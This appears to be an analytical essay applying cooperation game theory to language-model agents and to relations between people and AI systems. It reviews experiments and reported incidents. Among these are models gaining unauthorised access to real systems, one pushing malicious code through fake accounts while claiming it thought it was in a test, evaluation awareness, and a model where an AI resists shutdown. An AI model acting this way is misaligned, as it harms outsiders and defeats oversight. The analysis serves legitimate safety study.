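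An apology may make the newest models more likely to cooperate after being exploited. In the experiment by Ufeoshi and colleagues, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly always apologised after exploiting a partner, and the exploited partner then cooperated 66 percent of the time for GPT-5.5 and 46 percent for Gemini. An exploited Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 76 percent of the time if the other side had apologised and 46 percent if not. However, the models chose whether to apologise, so the situations that prompted an apology may also have favoured forgiveness.

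### Returning to cooperation after a feud

Unlike a pair of tit-for-tat players, most models sometimes leave mutual defection, though the rates vary from 8 percent a round to nearly 100.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues studied the case closest to this report's subject, a long game with errors. When Gemma-3-12B played without messages under its neutral persona, it returned to cooperation after mutual defection only 9 percent of the time. In one such game, the two agents cooperated for a few rounds, until one defected to test the other. They then retaliated in different rounds. By round 20 both had concluded that the other was unlikely to cooperate again, and they defected until the end.

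When the agents could send each other a free, non-binding message after each move, the rate at which they returned to cooperation rose to 22 percent. In one game with messages, both agents defected in rounds 16 and 17, one wrote that it hoped they could both cooperate from then on, and both cooperated in round 18. This is the best evidence so far that announcements help models escape mutual defection when moves can go wrong, as Osgood would have expected. However, it comes from one fairly small model, and even with messages the agents stayed in mutual defection most of the time.

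The frontier models in Ufeoshi and colleagues' study did far better after mutual defection. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always apologised and then cooperated at least 99 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.8 cooperated 79 percent of the time when it apologised and 51 percent when it did not. Mistral Large 3 cooperated only 49 percent of the time after apologising, but 94 percent when it did not apologise. A partner therefore cannot rely on an apology as a promise to cooperate.

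These high rates do not show that the newer models could end a real feud. The models read about only one or two past rounds, which they had not played, whereas a feud has a longer history of hostility. Each model also faced a copy of itself. Za, Panos and Čuhel report in *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* that models cooperate as much with a stranger whose choices they expect to match their own as with a copy of themselves. A model that expects its partner to choose as it does has a good reason to cooperate that is unrelated to forgiveness.

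### Answering an unprompted concession

To measure this response, an experimenter would let a model and its partner defect for several rounds, have the partner cooperate without explanation, and record the model's next move. The partner would then keep cooperating in some games and stop in others. None of these studies reports this test, though some come close.

In Affonso's figures, the gap between a model's cooperation rates after cooperation and after defection may overstate r, the responsiveness defined earlier, because most of the gap could come from pairs that stayed cooperative. GRIM, for example, would show a large gap even though it defects after every concession made during a feud. The gap therefore doesn't establish that a concession would be worthwhile, even for the 17 of 25 models where it exceeds the running example's threshold of about 0.35.

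Payne and Alloui-Cros's middle column comes closer to showing how models respond to a concession, since it covers cases where the model has just defected while its partner cooperated. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated next in 16 percent of these cases, compared with 15 percent after mutual defection, so the partner's cooperation made almost no difference. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were 65 and 40 percent. In many of these cases, the model had just broken a period of cooperation, so its response to a concession during a long feud could be quite different.

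If the figures did hold during a feud, persistence would matter even more than with a tit-for-tat partner. After a round in which both sides cooperated, Gemini cooperated again 99 percent of the time. A partner who kept conceding would wait about six rounds for Gemini to cooperate, three for GPT-4o mini and one or two for Claude 3 Haiku. In the running example with w = 0.9, cooperating throughout would earn about 9 points with Gemini, while tit-for-tat would earn about 4.5 (own calculations, assuming that the model reacts only to the last round). The concessions would do little to make Gemini cooperate, but the partner would already be cooperating when Gemini did.

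GPT-4's reported behaviour, by contrast, is evidence against repeated concessions, which are wasted if a model never returns to cooperation whatever its partner does. It therefore matters whether a model responds slowly or not at all, and an average over one round cannot show which.

Singh and colleagues included opponents that switched from defection to cooperation mid-game, which resembles a sustained initiative. However, they report a single adaptation time for all kinds of switch, 3.7 rounds for the models and 5.4 for people. Their introduction describes models as slower to adapt than people, and their conclusion describes people as more cooperative in the long run, but their table shows that the models adapted faster and cooperated more after a switch. The study had only ten human participants and does not name the models, so it is weak evidence either way.

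The design used by Ufeoshi and colleagues includes the missing case in one condition, where the models read that both players had defected and that one had then cooperated while the other defected again. The design should yield 120 such records per model with each player in the conceding role, but the main results pool them with records that began differently. Analysing them separately could give a first estimate, although because of the apologies, it would apply to explained concessions rather than silent ones.

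A second experiment in the same paper allowed an apologising model to take over some of its partner's penalty points. Only Mistral did so after mutual defection. It took on points every time, an average of 2, but both agents then cooperated in only 8 of 30 cases. After one-sided exploitation, GPT-5.5 took on points in 29 of 30 cases and mutual cooperation always followed, but for Claude mutual cooperation was rarer when it took on points (3 of 14 cases) than when it did not (9 of 16). The same sacrifice may lead one model to cooperate but not another.

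Announcements can also help deceivers. Tirapongprasert and colleagues found that Gemma broke about 1 percent of its promises to cooperate under a neutral persona and 84 percent under a deceptive one. In the two-player game, the deceiver's partners could stop cooperating, and simulated selection eliminated deceivers when messages were allowed. In a four-player game where everyone shared the benefits, a deceiver among three benevolent agents earned 7.1 points a round with messages and 3.8 without. Announced concessions are safest when a player can stop cooperating with a partner who abuses them.

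### How far these results carry over

Models are trained on writing about the prisoner's dilemma, including the advice to be nice and forgiving, so they may be playing the game the way they learned it should be played. Affonso called the moves by random letters, but this does not solve the problem, because the basic version used the same payoffs as Axelrod's tournaments and the models' written reasoning still contained words such as "cooperate" and "equilibrium". Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models did not rely purely on memorisation, because they adjusted to opponents and uncertain endings that no textbook describes, and because models presumably trained on the same literature played differently. Their argument is convincing, but it does not establish whether a model would be as forgiving in a dispute that it did not recognise as a game.

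The wording of the prompt also affects the results. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini produced under a cooperative instruction cooperated with each other 100 percent of the time, while those it produced under an aggressive instruction did so less than 1 percent of the time. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023) found that changing only the story around a game also changed older models' choices. An agent working for a company would have long instructions about its job, which might affect its behavior more than the habits it shows in a game without them.

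The models play for points, so a model that scores badly loses nothing it can use later, and nobody it works for loses money. These studies also do not test perception errors, because the games give both players the same accurate record of past moves. The flipped moves in Tirapongprasert and colleagues' experiment are implementation errors, which both players see as they happened. One perception error did occur by accident when Claude Opus 4.8, in a message recorded by Ufeoshi and colleagues, proposed that both agents "cooperate" by choosing the option that meant defection, and both then defected.

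Results for one model also do not predict the next version's behavior well. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50 percent in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 percent in GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash models it rose from 8 to 57 percent over four generations. Claude 3 Haiku was unusually forgiving, but Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated after only 5 percent of defections, although it faced different opponents.

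There are still good reasons to take the results seriously. Deployed models also receive their situation as text and often respond to a record of earlier exchanges, so these games are closer to their normal activity than a laboratory game is to diplomacy. Some findings also recur across laboratories. GPT-4o mini was more forgiving than Gemini 2.5 Flash in both Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments and Affonso's games, despite different prompts and game lengths. The differences between models are also too large to ignore, since a policy of conceding first would get a very different response from Claude Opus 4.6 than from GPT-5 Nano.

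Affonso spent $1,950 on nearly 52,000 trials, so a developer could afford to run the missing test on the exact model it planned to use. The test would cover silent, announced and repeated concessions, with and without misread moves.

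## Which strategy suits people and AI systems that misread each other

GRIT and tit-for-tat both depend on there being a next round. There has been one in the games that language models have played so far, where an exploited player loses a few points and plays on, but there may not be one between people and a powerful AI system, where one hostile move could end the game.

### A game that one attack can end

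In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein set out a simple model of conflict with two players, humanity and AI, each of which can attack or ignore the other. They define an attack as anything that would permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, so shutting down or retraining an AI system counts as one.

| | AI ignores | AI attacks |
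|---|---|---|
| Humans ignore | 3,000 each | Humans 0, AI 5,000 |
| Humans attack | Humans 5,000, AI 0 | 1,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1,000 when they could have had 3,000. Salib and Goldstein intend the model for AI systems of moderate power, which people can't reliably control but which would still risk something in a conflict. They consider today's systems weaker than that.

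Penalties don't help in this game, because an AI system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. Basic protections, such as a right not to be deleted, look more promising because they give the system something to gain from obeying, but Salib and Goldstein reject them as a safety measure, partly because they work only with the right payoffs. A protection has to be worth more than 1,000 points to the AI, or the AI does better by fighting back. It also has to leave people with more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving the AI alone. People can meet both conditions by giving up 1,500 if a one-sided attack earns them 5,000, but no protection meets both if the attack earns them 3,999.

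Their other reason is that such protections are not credible. Every protection requires people to give something up, and they give up more as the system's work becomes more valuable, so they always have a reason to withdraw it. A system that expects them to withdraw it is back in the original game. People who expect AI to grow stronger also have a motive to strike while they still can.

Salib and Goldstein would instead give AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue. A contract not to attack would be worthless, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it and nobody left to sue. But courts could enforce small trades, such as some computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each side gains 3 points per trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 points it could have gained by attacking.

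That count leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein are too optimistic when they say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary. If each side values the next trade at w times the present one, all future trades together are worth at most 3/(1 − w), which exceeds 5,000 only if w is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, w can be that high only if the chance that the relationship ends for some other reason is below about 20 percent a year. With one trade a week, that chance must be below about 3 percent (own calculations). Peace through trade therefore requires either very frequent trade or a relationship that is very unlikely to end for other reasons.

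Tit-for-tat also fails after a successful attack, because the side that would retaliate can no longer move. Forgiveness and contrition can't help then either. Misreading is therefore more dangerous than in the donation game, where forgiving players still cooperate most of the time when they misread one move in twenty. Here, each side has a small chance in each round of mistaking peaceful behaviour for the start of an attack and striking first. If that chance is above about 6 in 10,000, a deliberate attack earns more than continued trade, even for a player who values the future as much as the present (own calculation).

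However, the model has no small hostile moves. It puts a war against humanity and a routine round of retraining in the same category. In practice, people can revoke a permission or restrict a system's access to the internet, and a system can refuse a task or withhold information. Both sides can survive misreading moves like these, so GRIT and tit-for-tat can be useful here.

### Misreadings on both sides

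People sometimes mistake harmless AI behaviour for something worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests new models, built a monitor to detect cheating in its tests and had to revise it several times to reduce false alarms. Companies also deliberately accept some false alarms. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model's safeguards will continue to block some harmless uses because the company wanted a wider safety margin.

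People also miss harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, which happened in January, only in August, in transcripts that the earlier scan had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. When harm is this rare, most of the transcripts flagged by even a very good detector would be harmless. A detector that wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in 10,000 would have produced about 48,000 false alarms in that search (own calculation).

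AI systems also misread their situation. In those four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error made this untrue. In a separate AISI test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and this time its internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 runs out of 43 in which the model went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations. In the worst case, AISI (2026) reports, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it.

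Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models. This behaviour is hard to describe as an honest perception error. If a system says it thought a situation was a test, people should give that excuse less weight than they would an ordinary misunderstanding.

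The same suspicion could lead a system to dismiss a sincere offer as a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case AISI tested that it might be under evaluation. The model was in fact being evaluated, so the result doesn't show how often it would mistake a real offer for a test. But offering a system more freedom and watching what it does with it closely resembles a safety test. Developers also have to invent situations to test models, which gives a model good reason to doubt what they tell it.

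The evidence is thinnest on whether AI systems mistake routine safeguards for hostility. Salib and Goldstein cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, but resistance does not show that a model misunderstood the attempt. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access and added real-time monitoring before resuming most of its work (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). These were general precautions, but a system that suddenly lost its internet access might treat the change as a punishment or as the first step towards shutdown. Osgood wanted governments to announce their concessions, and people have as much reason to explain their restrictions to AI systems.

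Even specialists find it hard to judge what a model would do outside a test. In the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low, where it had previously said very low, because incidents in security tests made it less certain. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses one measure of this. In 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. The post points out that Anthropic gives little indication of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. For an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, the Institute for Security and Technology's *What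 Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* gives a figure of about 29 percent for transcripts in which the model privately considered that it was in a test. The two figures measure different things, so they don't establish a trend.

Suppose a system is as likely to be hostile as benign, and a hostile one behaves well only in tests it recognises. If it recognises 43 percent of tests, one clean result raises the chance that it is benign from 50 to 70 percent. Ten clean results would make it almost certain that the system is benign if each test had a separate 43 percent chance of being recognised. But if a hostile system always recognises the same kind of test, ten clean results on that kind are no stronger evidence than one (own calculation, using the 43 percent only as an illustration).

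One remedy doesn't require anyone to read the situation correctly. In Claude's constitution, a published description of the character and conduct it wants from the model, Anthropic asks Claude to behave the same way whether or not it suspects a test. If Claude did so reliably, mistaking real people for simulated ones would do no harm. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model fell far short of that standard.

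### What GRIT and tit-for-tat take for granted

Both strategies come from games between players who persist over time, know what they want and can affect each other. AI systems only partly fit this description.

| Assumption | Why tit-for-tat needs it | Why GRIT needs it | People and present AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lasting player with memory | The reply has to reach whoever made the move | Trust has to grow over several steps | People keep records, but a system may not, and a successor may soon replace it |
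| Stable preferences | The same incentive has to work next time | A returned concession has to say something about later behaviour | Training can change them, and they may vary with the setting |
| Comparable power | Each side has to be able to make defection costly | The conceding side has to be able to defend itself | People hold most of the power for now |
| Moves that players can verify and reverse | A player copies what it sees | The partner has to notice the step, and a bad step must do limited damage | People can log much of what a system does, but a system can rarely check what people tell it |

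The assumption of memory looks weakest at first. Salib and Goldstein cite a January 2026 notice in which OpenAI announced that it would retire four models from ChatGPT at the same time. A system that knows its retirement date is like a player who knows which round is the last, and some language models have defected in that round. A concession to one model may also go unreturned if its successor has different aims. But later models can learn from public records how people treated earlier ones, so a developer's reputation may outlast any single model.

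Salib and Goldstein suggest that many copies of an AI system with the same goals amount to a single player if they can coordinate. But a system that holds ten million conversations a day and gives false cause for alarm in one per million would seem to defect ten times a day. If people answered each alarm by restricting every copy, the restrictions would never end. It makes more sense to respond to each incident separately, and to restrict the whole system only when several incidents have a common cause.

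An AI system also doesn't have to be simply benign or hostile, as players in Kydd's model are. Anthropic's risk report considers pervasive misalignment separately from misalignment that appears only in some contexts. A system might return every concession in office work and still behave badly in a security test, as Mythos 5 did. People should therefore be careful about carrying trust from one kind of work to another.

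A weak AI system can do little when people break their promises to it, so people lose little by breaking them, and the system has little reason to believe those promises. People also risk little by trying a concession now, while the system is weak, but that may change. A system that expects to be stronger later has reason to behave well in the meantime, whatever its goals, much like the rising states that Yoder describes.

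A policy of small concessions has to leave out steps that can't be reversed, however generous they would look. A developer who keeps the old version of a model can undo its retraining, but nobody can recall a model whose weights are already on thousands of computers. Damage to outsiders is often irreversible too.

### When one side trains the other

In ordinary game theory, a player has to accept the partner's strategy and find the best reply to it, but a developer can try to rewrite an AI system's strategy. If a system abuses a permission, the developer can retaliate by withdrawing it, which gives the system a reason to act differently. The developer can also retrain the system, which changes how it responds to reasons. If people had complete and accurate control over the results of training, they would need neither GRIT nor tit-for-tat.

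Training acts on the behaviour that developers notice. Suppose a monitor catches nine violations in ten, and training removes only the kinds it catches. The system then has a spotless record but still commits the remaining tenth. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour after such training than before it. This may partly explain a disagreement. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

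Training also makes concessions a poor way to learn about the other side. In Kydd's model, a returned concession is informative because a hostile player would rather not make it. But a system that developers have trained to return concessions may do so regardless of how it would act with more freedom.

Announcements also work differently when people make them to an AI system. In Osgood's strategy, a government that announces a concession gives its rival information. Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution mainly for the model and uses it in training, so a statement of goodwill in the document both informs the model and shapes it. If the model then acts as though it trusts people, it is hard to tell whether the trust came from the evidence or from the training. Steps that require people to give something up outside training, such as a law that binds the developer, have less of this problem.

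### Making the first concession while AI is weak

The case for conceding first is strongest in the period before AI systems can do much harm. In Salib and Goldstein's model, contract rights turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, a game in which each side wants to cooperate if the other cooperates and to attack if the other attacks, so mutual attack remains possible. If peaceful trade is worth V points in total, a player should keep the peace only if the chance that the other side will do so is above 1,000/(V − 4,000). That threshold is 91 percent at V = 5,100, where trade is worth barely more than an attack, 50 percent at 6,000, and 10 percent at 14,000 (own working). Unless the gains from trade are very large, the fear that the other side will attack can be enough to cause war.

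Salib and Goldstein therefore favour granting rights early. People could force a weak system to work entirely for them, so giving up part of that advantage is a costly signal that they intend to cooperate later. Once the system is dangerous, the same grant would look like a response to pressure. More basically, people have to move first because a conditional policy can't punish misbehaviour by a system that owns nothing and expects deletion.

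Their proposal is much larger than a GRIT step, since a general right to make contracts would change the whole legal system. They consider the objection that people might never be able to reverse it, and answer that people would probably unite to override the rights after a frightening incident. This reassures people but weakens the signal to AI systems. A right that people would revoke after a scare protects a system least when it most needs protection, which is when people have misread something harmless. The grant would be more convincing if it stated in advance what counts as a violation and let someone other than the developer decide whether one had occurred. Boyd and Mathew's arbitrators make the same kind of decision when two players disagree about who defected.

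### Rewarding only good behaviour

Supporters of strict reciprocity can point out that nobody has measured how present models respond to an unprompted concession after a feud. An initiative is worthwhile only if wrb is greater than c, and r could be close to zero. Models have also attacked real people and organisations in tests and justified it with bad reasoning. On this view, a system should earn each new freedom by its conduct and lose it by misconduct. AISI took a similar approach to its own testing when it paused the riskiest tests and resumed them after meeting conditions it had set in public.

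The argument is stronger if missing a hostile act does more harm than restricting a harmless system. If it does 100 times as much harm, people should restrict the system whenever the chance of hostility is above about 1 percent (own calculation). Few people would want a power company or a hospital to wait for better evidence before doing so.

But this caution creates a lot of negative noise. If people act on a 2 percent chance of wrongdoing, 98 of every 100 restrictions fall on systems that did nothing wrong. To the systems, nearly all of these restrictions are unprovoked defections, and if a system retaliates, people will take that as confirmation of their suspicion. People can reduce this danger without becoming less vigilant by making their usual response small and temporary. They might cut off a system's internet access for a day while they investigate a suspicious action, and reserve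 retraining or shutdown for clear cases.

Strict reciprocity also relies heavily on the record of past conduct, which is what people find hardest to read. A policy that rewards clean results rewards hidden misconduct as well as good conduct, and tests can't be used to tell the two apart if AI systems behave differently in tests than in real work.

### Treating AI as neither a partner nor a rival

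Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, rejects the idea that people and AI systems have a relationship at all. He argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026) that AI systems are not conscious and have no innate preferences or underlying motivations. If he is right, there is no one to make a concession to, and an AI system that breaks into a company's computers needs better design and a more secure test environment.

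A similar conclusion can be reached without taking a view on consciousness. The developer chooses the system's memory, its available moves and much of what it aims for, so calling both of them players may hide who is responsible. AISI holds that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected. A secure environment works equally well against a hostile system and a confused one, and it is neither a concession nor a retaliation. For the systems of 2026, securing the environment seems to deserve most of the effort.

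Suleyman has a further objection to conciliation, which he repeated in a podcast interview that TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026) covered in December. He argues that if developers tell a model during training that its welfare matters, the model will be much harder to control. It may come to act as though it is entitled to freedoms and protections, and people may be unable to contain a system that is also more capable than they are. EconoTimes' *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control* (2026) notes that he is objecting to a training choice, and that the objection does not depend on any finding that Claude has experiences.

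The worry is reasonable, especially since training can create expectations that a later refusal would disappoint, but it applies to offers that come with claims about welfare or rights. Salib and Goldstein's case for rights doesn't depend on consciousness or welfare, only on whether a system behaves as if it were pursuing goals. People could offer such a system a limited permission without telling it that it can suffer or that it has a right to the permission. A system with something to lose may even be easier to govern, because people can then respond to small offences with small penalties. Developers could also compare models that differ only in whether their training included welfare language, to test whether that language makes them resist correction. Until someone does, Suleyman's prediction is a good reason to keep offers separate from claims about welfare, and a weaker reason to make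 no offers.

The view that neither game fits people and AI systems becomes less convincing as the systems grow more capable. Mythos 5 created fake accounts to influence a stranger, which is strategic behaviour whatever caused it. If a system's conduct depends on what it expects people to do, people have to consider its likely conduct when choosing their own.

### One small permission as an example

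The following is reasoning from the conditions derived earlier, with invented numbers. It is not a finding about any real system.

Suppose a company lets an AI coding agent publish changes to a project's documentation without prior approval. The permission lasts thirty days, all logging and monitoring stay in place, and people can undo any change. The company hopes the agent will, in return, report more of its own mistakes in the rest of its work.

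With b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.9, the company gains from the permission only if r is above 0.37. It can estimate r by giving the permission to a randomly chosen half of otherwise identical agents. If they report 60 percent of their mistakes and the others report 50 percent, r is 0.1, and the company gets back only 0.27 points for each point it gives up. To be worthwhile as an initiative, the permission would have to raise the reporting rate from 50 to 87 percent. If the company misjudges one case in ten in both directions, it will measure a true r of 0.37 as only 0.30, so it should correct for this before deciding to withdraw the permission (own calculations).

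In reality the company might lose nothing by granting the permission, because it saves reviewers' time. Then it is worth granting without any return, but it isn't evidence of the company's goodwill, since a company that cared only about profit would grant it too. Most of the autonomy that businesses give to AI agents is probably of this kind. To signal goodwill, the company would have to give up something it would rather keep, such as some computing time for work the agent chooses, and the agent would have to value it. If Suleyman is right that the agent has no preferences to satisfy, the measured r should be close to zero, and the company will have given up little to learn that.

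A month of documentation work without problems would not show that the agent is safe to put in charge of a live system. In Kydd's model, when trust is 20 percent, the first step must risk at least 40 percent of the later stakes, or a hostile player may behave well and wait. Documentation work risks far less than 40 percent of what is at stake in a live system. The sensible next step is slightly larger, perhaps minor code changes that the company can also undo. The agent's record with documentation should count for little when the company considers anything irreversible.

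The company should decide beforehand how to respond to violations. If the agent edits a file slightly outside its permission, people can undo the edit, look for an innocent explanation and continue the trial. After a second such edit, they can suspend the permission for a week and then offer it again. People can be lenient about these small edits because one more does little damage. If the agent conceals a change or tries to reach systems outside the project, the trial ends at once, even if the agent described the whole situation as a test in its reasoning.

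The agent may suspect a test from the start, and the company can't remove that suspicion by denying it. But the company can build a record of keeping its word by stating the terms truthfully and leaving the permission in place for the full thirty days. If it has to withdraw the permission early for an unrelated reason, such as a security update, it should give the reason at the time and restore the permission afterwards. Otherwise the agent can't tell routine maintenance from retaliation.
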